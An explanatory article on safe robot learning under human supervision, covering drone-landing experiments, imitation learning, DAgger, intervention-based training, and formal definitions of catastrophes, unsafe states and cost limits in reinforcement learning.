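# Safe robot learning under human supervision: what intervention means and how safety in training is measured

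## How a robot learns while a person supervises it

In safe robot learning under human supervision, a robot learns a skill by practising it while a person, the supervisor, watches and can override the robot. Engineers use learning for tasks too complicated to program by hand. But a robot practising in the physical world can break itself or hurt someone before it has learned what to avoid. In *Physical AI*, an October 2026 survey of the field, Gao, Gautam and colleagues still conclude that safe trial and error on real robots requires human oversight and physical safeguards.

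### The landing task

The example of a drone learning to land on a small platform can explain most of the terms used here. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) studied this task in a realistic flight simulator, so no real aircraft was at risk.

The *state* is the full physical situation at one moment, including the drone's position, tilt and speed, the platform's location and the wind. The drone's software receives only partial information about the state, called an *observation*. Here, each observation was 15 numbers covering the drone's own position and motion and the location and size of the landing pad in the image from a downward-facing camera. An *action* is one setting of the four joystick commands (roll, pitch, yaw and throttle). The *policy* is the learned rule that turns an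 observation into an action. Here it was a small neural network that produced a new action 10.5 times a second.

An *episode* is one attempt at the task. The drone starts at a random spot at a fixed height, and the episode ends when the drone touches the pad or the ground, or after 500 steps (about 48 seconds). A touchdown within half a metre of the pad's centre counts as a success.

A *reward* is a numerical score for what has just happened, for instance 1 for a successful landing and 0 for everything else. Reinforcement learning methods adjust a policy to raise the total reward over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. To find out which actions bring high rewards, the robot must try some whose results it cannot yet predict, which is called *exploration*. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues,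 2026) describes a simple and widely used method in which the robot picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates best. A drone choosing from a fixed set of commands this way, with ε at 5%, would take a random action about every two seconds.

### Four ways to teach

A person can spare the robot much of this trial and error. Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern (2018), in *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction*, sort the methods into demonstration, intervention and evaluation, according to who controls the robot. Labelling, which they do not list separately, belongs with these three because the robot flies itself while the person supplies the actions it should have taken.

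| Form of teaching | Who controls the robot | What data result |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The person, for the whole episode | The person's actions, in states the person reached |
| Evaluation | The robot | Scores or preferences attached to the robot's behaviour |
| Labelling | The robot | The person's recommended actions, in states the robot reached |
| Intervention | The robot, until the person overrides it | The person's corrective actions, in states the robot had got into |

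In imitation learning, or behaviour cloning, an algorithm fits the policy to demonstrations by reducing the squared difference between the policy's commands and the pilot's. The robot does not explore while it collects the data, so *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source robot-learning library, lists reduced risk among the method's advantages. However, the pilot does all the flying, and the method fails if the pilot cannot do the task.

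Evaluating a robot's actions is easier for a person than controlling the robot. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) gives the example of a many-jointed arm in a cramped space, which a person may be unable to steer but can easily judge. But if the robot acts faster than a person can react, nobody can tell which action a score refers to. People's standards also shift as the robot improves, so an action they praised in the first hour may get a bad score in the third. A score given after an action also comes too late to prevent it.

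In learning from intervention, a person takes control when the robot gets into trouble. In the landing task, the supervisor did this by holding down a trigger on the joystick. While they held it, the drone followed their commands, which were also added to the training data. Goecks and colleagues compared training on 20 demonstrations with training on 10 demonstrations followed by 10 supervised episodes. Policies trained with the mixed method landed successfully in 90% of test runs, compared with 76% for demonstrations alone, and needed 38% fewer recorded samples. Only four people took part, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but an older result about the limits of copying suggests that the mixed method should do better.

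### Drift away from the demonstrations

A good pilot keeps the drone roughly above the pad, so the recordings only show it there. The copied policy is slightly less exact, so the drone drifts a little to one side and the pad moves to the edge of the camera image. The policy must then choose an action in a state that no recording covers. Its choice is likely to be worse than the last one, and the drone drifts further.

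In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012), Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues used a pilot's recorded flights to train a controller for a real quadrotor in a forest. The pilot turned away from trees early, so most of the recordings showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned controller came closer to trees than the pilot ever had, and then needed hard turns that were not in the data.

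The number of mistakes can grow quickly with the length of the task. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in states the expert visits. If an error didn't affect later steps, an episode of T steps would contain about Tε errors. But a single error can carry the robot into unfamiliar states where it errs at every remaining step. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that the expected number of mistakes is then at most T²ε, because the first error can happen at any of T steps and affect up to T steps. For a 500-step landing with an error rate of one in ten thousand, the expected number rises from 0.05 mistakes per episode to as many as 25. Some problems do reach this worst case, but a particular drone may make fewer mistakes.

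More demonstrations do not always help. In a kart-racing game, the same three researchers found that a kart steered by a policy trained to copy a human driver kept falling off the track, no matter how many of the driver's laps they added to the training data. The laps were nearly all alike, and none showed how to recover from the edge of the track.

### DAgger, and what a label cannot do

Their remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the expert's advice in the states that the learner itself gets into:

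1. Record the expert doing the task, and fit a first policy to the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and fit a new policy to the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and at the end keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In the general version, a weighted random choice determines at each step whether the robot takes the expert's action or the policy's, and the probability of taking the expert's action decreases each round. The simple version, in which the policy has full control from the second round on, often worked best. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

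DAgger's mathematical guarantee is that the total cost of the best policy it finds exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε. Here ε measures errors in states the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When an expert can repair a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the excess grows in proportion to T, which is much better than the T² of plain copying. When no one can repair the mistake, as with a crash, u may be as large as T, and the advantage over plain copying disappears. The guarantee also covers only the resulting policy, not the rounds of practice that produce it. In the kart game, falling off the track during practice did no harm because the software put the kart back in the middle of the track.

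In the forest flights, the pilot moved a joystick while the policy flew the drone. The computer stored the pilot's commands as training labels but sent only the policy's commands to the motors. If the drone was heading for a tree and the pilot pushed the stick hard right, that command could improve the next policy but did not change the drone's course.

Pilots also found it hard to give good labels. Because the aircraft didn't respond to their commands, they turned the stick too far, and they reacted late to the drone's sudden moves. Ross and colleagues drew a line on the video to show roughly where the pilot's command would have led, and let the pilot label recordings played at a third of real speed. Slow replay gives better labels, but the pilot can only provide them after the flight.

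For safety, the researchers also let the pilot take over or force an emergency landing, which is intervention rather than labelling. The drawback is that the recordings then leave out the states in which the current policy would have crashed. The researchers argue that the guarantee still holds if some learnable policy can stay inside the safe region. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) later built a version of the method around human takeover, partly because people give better corrections when they can feel the machine respond.

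### Learning about harm by causing it

Reinforcement learning needs no expert to name the right action, and this makes its safety problem worse. Take Q-learning, a classic method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow from action a in state s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the robot has reached, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a crash brings a reward of −100, α is 0.1, and all estimates start at zero. The estimate for "full descent, one metre above the ground" stays at zero until the first crash, which lowers it to −10. The formula could not have lowered it earlier, because the correction uses only what the robot has experienced.

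A neural network generalizes what the drone learns from a crash to similar states and actions, so the drone need not crash at every possible height and tilt, but it still has to crash at least once. More generally, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) argue in *Trial without Error* that a robot with no prior knowledge and no predictive model of its world avoids a disastrous action only after trying that action or a similar one. The textbook convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often, which, taken literally, includes the actions that crash the drone.

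Punishing a robot for crashes may not stop them, even if its supervisor is willing to accept a few early ones. Saunders and colleagues tested this in video games, where they declared certain outcomes catastrophic and punished the program for each one without preventing it. In Pong, the penalty was larger than everything the program could earn in an episode. Catastrophes became rare, but their rate never settled at zero, because the network gradually lost what it had learned about the forbidden zone and had to enter it again to relearn it.

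Prior knowledge from demonstrations gives the robot a much safer starting point than random behaviour and saves a great deal of practice, although further reinforcement learning can make the robot unsafe again. In the landing task, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that received only a success-or-failure signal could not land the drone after 1,000 episodes with all four commands. When the researchers fixed the descent and the heading, leaving two commands to learn, it succeeded every time after about 500 episodes. The supervised policies used 20 episodes. They had a person's actions to copy, so the comparison is uneven, but it shows how many failures unaided trial and error can require.

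### What simulation leaves over

One solution is to let the robot crash in a simulator, as the landing drone did, and this works well for some tasks. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) cites drone-racing policies that learned in simulation and then beat human champions.

No simulator is exact, however, and a policy that trains in one may come to depend on its errors. Turbulence is chaotic and hard to model. A weak battery delivers less voltage, so the motors produce less torque than they did in simulation, and simulators rarely include this effect. They also simplify how surfaces grip, slip and deform on contact. A landing drone meets all three problems in its last metre. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that transferring a policy to the real machine can endanger the robot and anyone near it. People are harder to simulate than air or batteries, and safety matters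 most in tasks that involve them. Simulation can move most of the early failures off the hardware, but the remaining failures show up only when the real robot flies.

Many current systems therefore keep a person at the controls while the real robot learns. HIL-SERL, a prominent example, starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations and lets an operator take over during reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues report that its average success rate was 100%, compared with 49.7% for a policy trained by imitation, and *LeRobot* gives a training time of one to two hours. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), which proposes to automate part of the operator's job, such systems generally still rely on the operator to watch, decide when to step in and supply the correction.

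### Two separate questions

A finished policy's success rate, even at 100%, doesn't show what the robot broke or nearly broke during training. *Training-time safety* is how little harm the robot and supervisor together cause while the robot learns, and *deployment safety* is how little harm the finished policy causes when it acts without the supervisor.

Safety during training can differ from the safety of the finished policy in either direction. The kart fell off the track in its early rounds but ended with a policy that never fell. Its early falls were harmless only because the track was in a game. In the forest, a pilot stood ready to take over and a light tether restrained the drone during training. After three rounds, the finished controller still failed about once every 50 metres when it flew by itself through the more open of two test areas.

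## Safe learning defined as the ability of a person to intervene

In the drone-landing study, Goecks and colleagues define safe learning as "the ability of a human oracle to intervene" when catastrophic failure may be imminent. Goecks repeats the sentence word for word in the 2020 dissertation. A *human oracle* is an idealised supervisor whose judgement and corrections researchers assume to be right and available when needed.

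Under this definition, training is safe if a person can intervene, regardless of how often the drone crashes. Since failure only has to be *possibly* imminent, the supervisor may act on suspicion, so some interventions will turn out to have been unnecessary.

### The training loop

The definition is part of the Cycle-of-Learning, which Waytowich and colleagues modelled on how people teach each other. A teacher demonstrates, steps in while the student practises, and comments once the student has the basics. The robot goes through the same three stages, then learns by reinforcement, using a reward function inferred from the person's behaviour. It can move to the next stage when its performance reaches a set level, when the person has no more data to give, or when its own actions are expected to earn more reward than the person's. None of these criteria involves harm. The published procedure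 includes a step for human override only in the intervention stage, although Goecks and colleagues add that the user can return to closer control at any time.

The 2018 study built the first two stages:

1. The policy starts as a neural network with random weights, and the dataset of human actions is empty.
2. The supervisor flies whole episodes, and the software stores each observation together with the supervisor's command.
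3. The supervisor lets the policy fly and watches the video from the drone's camera.
4. When the drone departs from what the supervisor would do, they take over with the trigger, and their commands join the dataset.
5. The supervisor releases the trigger and the policy flies on.
6. Throughout, a separate process looks for new data and retrains the policy on batches of 64 samples, until the average squared error reaches 0.005 or the process hits a limit of 2,000 training rounds.

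Because retraining runs during the flight, a correction can change the drone's behaviour soon afterwards. Goecks and colleagues argue that long delays would force the supervisor to keep correcting the same mistake and could make training unstable. But immediate retraining also keeps changing the policy, so how the drone flew five minutes ago tells the supervisor less about what it will do next. For real robots handling objects, *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the policy fixed for a whole round of episodes so that the robots' behaviour stays stable.

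The software stores only the supervisor's commands, not the drone's own actions just before a takeover, so the policy receives examples of recovery but none marked as mistakes. The 2018 system also left out the original framework's reward signal, which was based on how strongly the person had to intervene.

### From the definition to a safer robot

Goecks and colleagues get from the definition to a better policy by an argument with five steps:

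1. The supervisor can foresee a catastrophic failure.
2. The supervisor can act before it happens.
3. The correction averts it.
4. The robot can therefore explore riskier states.
5. Data from those states make the policy more robust.

Under this definition, a supervisor is able to intervene if they can foresee a problem, respond quickly enough and correct it effectively. A supervisor who lacks any one of these abilities cannot intervene.

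*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out similar conditions for human oversight in general. The person needs causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A stop button that doesn't work gives no causal power. The five steps above leave out self-control and fitting intentions, presumably because an oracle is assumed to have them. Real supervisors may lack them, since they get bored and some may want to finish the session.

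### Foreseeing the failure and acting in time

Early in training, a person can usually predict trouble better than the robot, which has little experience of dangerous states. The person may also see what the robot's sensors miss. *HiL-ResRL* (2026), which describes a method for refining robot policies under supervision, gives the example of a plug that looks fully inserted from the robot's camera, though a human operator can tell it isn't.

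Recognising a failure is harder while it develops than afterwards. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *FailPoint-X*, asked an annotator to mark where each recorded failure of a simulated robot began. The onset was often ambiguous, so the annotator marked an interval, usually aiming for 10 to 40 frames, or half a second to two seconds. The annotator already knew that the run had failed, whereas a live supervisor has to judge the same moment without knowing how the run will end.

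Supervisors also watch for things other than danger. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to step in when its progress stalled, partly because they had been told to intervene when it was unsuccessful or making too little progress. That habit might not help when a drone is diving towards the ground, because the drone is still moving. Supervisors in the landing study were told to correct any unwanted departure from their own way of flying, so their takeovers were not necessarily responses to danger either.

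Once the supervisor has seen the danger, they must decide and press the trigger, and the drone must respond. A drone one metre above the ground and descending at two metres a second will hit the ground in half a second. The supervisors in the landing study saw about 35 video frames a second while the policy chose 10.5 actions a second, so the display was probably not the limiting factor, but human reaction time may have been. According to *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), intervention outside a simulator also depends on sensing, communication and actuation. Someone supervising over a slow video link is therefore less able to prevent a crash than someone standing beside the robot with the same joystick.

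### Whether the correction works

Li and colleagues ran an unusually direct test of whether people can rescue a failing robot. They restored the simulation to moments within the marked failure intervals and had one operator take over and try to finish the task. The operator succeeded in 88.8% of attempts. The rest failed even though conditions were favourable, since the operator knew that something had gone wrong and had up to 90 seconds to fix it.

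That figure shows that we can't count on a practised operator to correct a robot's failure. It doesn't measure how often people avert catastrophes. Most of the failures were things like missed grasps and misplaced objects, which don't necessarily hurt anyone, and a good supervisor might have stepped in before the failure began.

Human corrections look less reliable when judged one action at a time. *Q-OIL* compared each correction with the action the robot would have taken, using a reference estimate of the reward that would follow. The human action was better in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Supervisors are therefore far from infallible, though this matters less when they only have to steer the robot away from a wall than when they have to guide it through a precise task such as threading a needle.

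In some states, the supervisor has no good correction to make. In *ARMADA* (2025), a robot that fails to hang a mug on its holder may leave the mug lying on its side on the table, a position from which even human operators find the task difficult. The system then rewinds the robot to an earlier point. In *HiL-ResRL*, the operator triggers an emergency reset when intervention can't get the robot out of a dangerous state. A reset can free an arm jammed against a socket, but it won't help a drone that has lost lift near the ground.

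The takeover itself can also make the robot jump suddenly. In *PAKT* (2026), a person can guide a robot arm by hand while holding down a button that pauses the policy. When the person takes over, the software resets the arm's target position to its measured position to reduce any jump. According to *PAKT*, this gives no formal guarantee about the worst-case force.

### Exploring riskier states

In the landing study, the drone's policy copied human actions and reached unfamiliar states through its own errors, not by seeking out risk. The supervisor decided how far to let it go, so riskier exploration meant in practice that the supervisor waited longer before taking over. Waiting can produce more informative data, but it leaves less time to rescue the drone.

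Advice on how to teach a robot well can encourage people to wait before intervening. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that in some highly uncertain states, letting the robot explore alone often works better than frequent guidance. It suggests that after a severe deviation, operators let the episode run until it times out, and intervene early only when such deviations recur. This advice assumes safety boundaries that hold while the person waits, but the landing study relied on the person to provide that boundary.

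A little arithmetic shows what the step from supervision to riskier exploration requires. Suppose a robot practising alone enters a dangerous state in a fraction p of its episodes, and every such state ends in harm. With a supervisor it explores more boldly and enters dangerous states in a fraction p′, and the supervisor fails to rescue it in a fraction q of those cases. The harm rate is then p′q, which is lower than p only if

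p′ / p < 1 / q.

If q were 11.2%, the operator's failure rate in the Li study, the limit would be about 9. A robot that entered dangerous states ten times as often under supervision would then do more harm than it would unsupervised. For a landing drone, q could be much lower or much higher. Goecks and colleagues measured neither q nor the change in exposure, so their claim that the robot explores risky regions "with a greater degree of safety" is still a plausible assumption.

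Exposure may also increase as people come to trust the safeguard. *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022) describes pilots who landed a drone with a software assistant. As their confidence grew, they flew faster and descended more aggressively. The average landing error rose from 0.08 to 0.11 metres, and four of the five failed assisted landings came in the final four landings. Without the assistant, the pilots improved with practice. Five failures is a small number, and the study is only an analogy because the machine was protecting the person. But a supervisor who has repeatedly caught the drone in time might well let it drift further before intervening again.

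A supervisor can't decide what to do from the risk of failure alone. As *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out, states with similar chances of failure may involve a skill the robot lacks, a target it can't reach or an unsafe transition. Practice makes sense for the missing skill but not for the unsafe transition.

### What the experiment tested

The 2018 experiment bears mainly on the last step, that corrections improve the policy. The four participants tried demonstrations alone, interventions alone and the mixed method. They used each method with 4, 8, 12 and 20 episodes, starting from a random policy each time. The researchers then tested the policies over 100 landings without human help.

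With 4 episodes, all three methods did about equally well. From 8 episodes on, the mixed method had the highest success rate and interventions alone had the lowest.

| Training episodes | Demonstrations only (± standard error) | Demonstrations, then interventions (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54.00% (± 8.95) | 74.75% (± 9.38) |
| 20 | 76.25% (± 2.72) | 90.25% (± 5.63) |

The 14-point gap at 20 episodes is a little over twice its standard error, assuming the two groups are independent. This is suggestive but not conclusive evidence of a difference.

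The mixed method reduced the number of human samples by 37.79% at 20 episodes, to an average of 1,574.5. If the software recorded the supervisor's commands at the drone's rate of 10.5 a second, the supervisor controlled the drone for about two and a half minutes instead of four. The supervisor still had to watch whenever the policy was flying the drone, so the method reduced the time spent on control but not the attention required. Goecks and colleagues list this constant supervision as a limitation.

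Learning from interventions alone worked badly because the drone began by flying at random and the supervisor had to correct it. The supervisor had the same trigger and the same nominal power to intervene as in the mixed condition, so meeting the definition of safe learning was not enough to produce a good policy.

The experiment also provides little evidence about robustness, because every episode began from an ordinary starting position and the success rates therefore don't measure recovery from trouble. Li and colleagues tested ordinary performance and recovery separately. On the first three of five difficulty levels, a policy trained only on human recoveries completed the task from 51.9% of new failure points, compared with 22.5% for a policy given the same amount of further training on ordinary demonstrations. From ordinary starting points, across all five levels, the recovery-trained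 policy succeeded only 14.0% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the original policy. Part of the drop occurred because the recovery-trained policy moved more slowly and ran out of time.

Mixing recoveries with demonstrations, which is closer to what Goecks and colleagues did, gave success rates of 45.3% from failure points and 27.5% from ordinary starts. Corrections can teach recovery, but they may make the policy perform worse in other situations.

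Learning to recover from a mistake is also different from learning to avoid it. Ankile and colleagues give the example of a robot that drops an object on the way to its target. The operator's correction teaches the robot to pick the object up again, but it would be more useful for the robot to learn to carry the object without dropping it. For large mistakes, they therefore have the operator finish the correction, return everything to the starting position, and demonstrate the whole task correctly. When the mistake would be a catastrophe, only learning to avoid it is useful.

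### The missing crash count

Goecks and colleagues report landing success and the amount of human data, but not how many times the drone crashed during training or how many takeovers prevented a crash. The dissertation repeats the experiment without adding either number. The experiment also had no comparison group trained the same way but without the trigger, so the results can't show that the power to intervene reduced crashes. This is unfortunate, because crashes in a simulator do no damage and are easy to count.

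Work from other years has the same omission. *UniIntervene++* keeps human override as an "external safety layer" for real robots, but reports only the success rate after training and the share of steps under human control.

### Safety as a power and safety as a record

"The training was safe" can mean either that someone was able to stop the robot or that no harm happened. Goecks and colleagues use the first meaning, but a reader who sees "safe training" in their title may well expect the second.

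Suppose a drone crashes while its supervisor is holding the joystick. The crash counts against the safety record, but whether the supervisor could have prevented it depends on why it happened. If they had two seconds to react but were looking at a phone, they could have prevented it, so the learning was still safe by the letter of the definition, though the drone's owner may find this hard to accept. If a gust of wind left them only a tenth of a second, they could not have prevented it, even with the joystick in hand.

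Sterz and colleagues would treat some of the cases involving phones differently, because they consider oversight ineffective when a job is so dull that a normal person can't keep their mind from wandering. In their view, a supervisor in that position lacks self-control. This stricter view is more sensible, but if researchers take every crash as proof that the supervisor lacked the power to intervene, they are only measuring the crash record. To avoid this, researchers have to state in advance which hazards the supervisor can stop, with how much warning and how reliably.

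Suppose another drone trains for 20 episodes with nobody there to stop it and happens not to crash. If the chance of a crash was 5% per episode, the drone had about a 36% chance of getting through all 20 unharmed. At the 95% confidence level, 20 clean episodes can't rule out a crash rate as high as about 14%. The clean record is therefore a poor guide to the next run, and whether a person could have intervened is a better test of safety here.

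Ankile and colleagues report that operator and robot together completed 98% of the episodes in which they collected training data. This figure counts finished tasks, so it does not show whether equipment was damaged. It also excludes the evaluation episodes in each round, when the robot worked without intervention.

### The case for the power reading

The best argument for defining safety as the ability to intervene is that somebody has to decide whether to switch the robot on before it has a safety record. They can check beforehand whether a trained supervisor is present, whether the trigger works and whether the drone will fly slowly enough to catch, but not how many times it will crash. For rare catastrophes, the record may stay uninformative for years, until after the harm has been done.

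Theory gives this argument some support. Saunders and colleagues wrote in 2017 that having a human ready to intervene was then the only way to prevent all catastrophes in reinforcement learning without a predictive model. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that has no mentor and must choose each time whether to act or abstain. Abstaining gives a reward of 0, while acting gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. Plaut proves that if every situation is far from anything familiar, the learner has no safe way to find out when acting would give a positive reward. Caution alone can't solve this problem, and a person who already knows what is dangerous supplies the missing information.

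Goecks and colleagues add that automatic safeguards might keep the robot out of states it needs to learn about, whereas a person can adapt to circumstances, but they did not compare the two. They also note that learning from interventions shifts the job of providing fail-safes from developers to users. They see this as an advantage because users can apply their own judgement and knowledge of the context. The advantage is smaller if users are given control of the robot and blamed for its failures without having the training or time to intervene.

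A person's ability to intervene makes it reasonable to expect fewer crashes with a competent supervisor than without one, as long as the robot practises in the same way. It doesn't establish how many fewer, whether the benefit would remain if the robot explored more boldly, or how the trained policy would behave without supervision. Researchers could measure this ability directly by staging failures at unannounced times in a simulator and counting how many the supervisor catches.

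Testers would first have to decide which hazards to stage. Gao and colleagues hold that a safety claim requires clearly defined hazards, intervention authority and evidence. The landing study clearly gives the authority to whoever holds the trigger, but it defines the hazards less clearly. Its half-metre rule for success would count even a gentle touchdown as a failure if the drone landed too far from the pad's centre. Its only criterion for catastrophic failure is serious damage to the drone, which leaves out injury to anyone standing underneath.

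## Which events count as unsafe

A supervisor who decides when to intervene has to know what to prevent. Researchers have proposed four main definitions of an unsafe event: an action the supervisor would never accept, entry into an unsafe state, too much expected harm, and loss of the ability to return to an earlier state. To compare them, suppose a robot arm is learning to carry a glass of water near the edge of a table where someone is sitting. The gripper may scratch the tabletop, the glass may fall and break, or the arm may injure the person's hand.

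### Actions the supervisor will not accept

Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the supervisor considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For a car learning to drive, hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic. Driving too slowly is a poor action, but the supervisor can tolerate it while the car learns.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) defines a catastrophe as an irreparable error. For example, good driving later can make up for lost time, but not for a crash. This definition usually agrees with one based on what supervisors would accept, but not always. Most supervisors would accept a permanent scratch on the table during training, but many would not accept a robot that bruises people's hands, even though a bruise heals in a week.

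Saunders and colleagues deliberately let the supervisor decide what counts as a catastrophe, so nobody has to write a formula for "about to crush a hand", which would be hard to get right. But the supervisor judges an action before its outcome is known, and few actions are certain to cause harm. The definition sets no threshold for how likely the harm must be. If the arm swings the glass quickly past the table's edge and the glass survives 19 times out of 20, two careful supervisors could disagree about whether the swing is catastrophic or just clumsy.

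### Unsafe states, and states where it is already too late

The second approach marks certain states as unsafe and requires the robot to stay out of them. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version in which people label the states, and credit it to Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. The 2008 paper actually uses a reward threshold instead of human labels. A step is *fatal* if its reward falls below the threshold, and every state then belongs to one of three classes:

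- A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee that a fatal step will never follow.
- A state is *critical* if a safe course still exists, but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state.
- All other states are *safe*.

Hans and colleagues tested this scheme on a simplified gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but it can cause humming in the combustion chamber that damages the turbine. The controller can change the fuel level f by at most 0.05 per step. At high output, the humming h becomes 2fh at each step, so it grows whenever f is above 0.5. A reward below −1 counts as fatal.

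Suppose the fuel level is 0.95 and the humming is 2. The reward is 3.48, close to the maximum of 3.61. Even if the controller then cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the humming rises to 3.6, 6.1 and 9.8 over the next three steps, and the reward falls to 2.77, 1.47 and −1.15. No other sequence of actions gives a higher reward on the third step. A supervisor who judged the turbine by its current reward would see nothing wrong until the damage was unavoidable.

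In robotics, *Inevitable collision states* defines the same idea geometrically, as a state from which the robot will eventually hit an obstacle whatever it does next. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a wall. It would have to brake at about 20 times the acceleration of gravity to stop in time.

The distance needed to stop is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the strongest possible braking. An arm that moves at one metre a second and can brake at two metres per second squared needs 25 centimetres to stop, and at half the speed it needs about 6. If a human supervisor has to stop the arm, it travels a further distance vt during the supervisor's reaction time t. With a reaction time of half a second, the faster arm covers 75 centimetres before it stops. The robot's own software can therefore still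 prevent some collisions when it is too late for the supervisor to do so. Slower movement shortens both the braking distance and the distance travelled during the reaction time.

Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe *locally avoidable* if a correction just before it would prevent it. If a robot arm is moving slowly towards someone's hand, for example, the supervisor can still stop it in the last few centimetres. Other catastrophes become unavoidable much earlier. A Pong player who is about to lose a point often can't save it, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames before. Similarly, a robot arm may have gripped a glass so badly ten seconds ago that the glass will slip whatever the supervisor does now.

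A supervisor only has to recognise the danger and know a safe action to prevent a locally avoidable catastrophe. Other catastrophes follow from an early mistake, and the supervisor must understand the task well enough to spot that mistake before anything looks wrong. Saunders and colleagues used only locally avoidable catastrophes in their Atari experiments, so their supervisors didn't need to be skilled at the games.

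Software can take over some of this work by reasoning backwards from the failure. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, had a robot arm lift an open bag of sweets. If the arm yanks the bag up too quickly, the sweets will spill even if it slows down at once. The researchers distinguish the *failure set*, in which sweets are already on the table, from the larger set of states in which a spill is inevitable. They find the larger set with the equation

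V(s) = min { ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

Here ℓ(s) is negative if state s is a failure and positive otherwise, and f(s, a) is the state that follows action a in state s. V(s) is the lowest value of ℓ the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from s onward. A negative V(s) means the robot can no longer avoid failure.

The training data only need labels that distinguish spills from acceptable states, which is much easier than judging whether a spill has become inevitable. The computation then depends on a learned model of what the robot's actions do. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that any assurance holds only relative to the failure labels and the data used to train that model.

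People make the calculation harder because they move. If the arm has to allow for everything a person might do, it can hardly move near an occupied table, since the person could reach into its path at any moment. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues found that a robot in a crowd would have to stop and wait too often for this reason, so they estimate the probability of a collision from each state and let the robot proceed if that probability is low enough. This is a sensible compromise, but it requires somebody to decide how much risk to accept.

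### A limit on expected cost

The *constrained Markov decision process* puts a number on the acceptable amount of harm. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function r, a distribution of starting states, and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The constrained version adds a cost function c, which charges for unsafe steps, and a limit d. The robot must find the policy π that solves

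maximise E[ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

The sums run over the steps t of an episode, and E is the average over episodes the policy would produce. A designer can use several cost functions, each with its own limit.

Ray and colleagues recommend setting a limit on a separate cost for harm as the standard formulation for safe exploration. If the designer instead subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward, they have to guess its size in advance. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to accept the harm, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. With a limit, the designer can state the requirement directly. A separate cost for striking a person can also be reused across tasks, whereas a reward for carrying glasses is of little use to a robot that folds laundry.

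As written, the limit applies to a single policy, so the finished policy may satisfy it even if the robot broke hundreds of glasses during training. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the policy used in every training episode to keep its expected cost below d. This is much harder to satisfy, because the robot must choose its first policy before it has any experience. The paper's guarantee assumes that the robot starts with an approximate model of its own dynamics, and that at least one policy would stay below the limit, with some margin, under every version of the dynamics that the model allows.

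A limit on average cost can still permit individual disasters. Suppose a broken glass has a cost of 20 and an injured hand 1,000, and the limit is an average of 5 per episode. A robot arm that breaks a glass in every third episode averages 6.7, which exceeds the limit. Another arm that breaks no glasses but injures a hand once in 500 episodes averages only 2, so it meets the limit even though it would injure about 20 hands over 10,000 training episodes.

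The designer can respond by directly limiting the probability of at least one injury in an episode to below some value ξ. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven types of limit and shows relationships among many of them. The probability of entering an unsafe state at least once can't exceed the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. A strict enough limit on expected cost therefore also limits the probability.

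The reverse doesn't hold. If the arm traps a hand for 100 steps, it adds 100 to the count of unsafe steps but causes one injury. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress that the two formulations are not equivalent, and extend a training method to handle either. They used it to train a small drone to fly between waypoints without collisions, although their practical version did not meet all the assumptions of their proofs.

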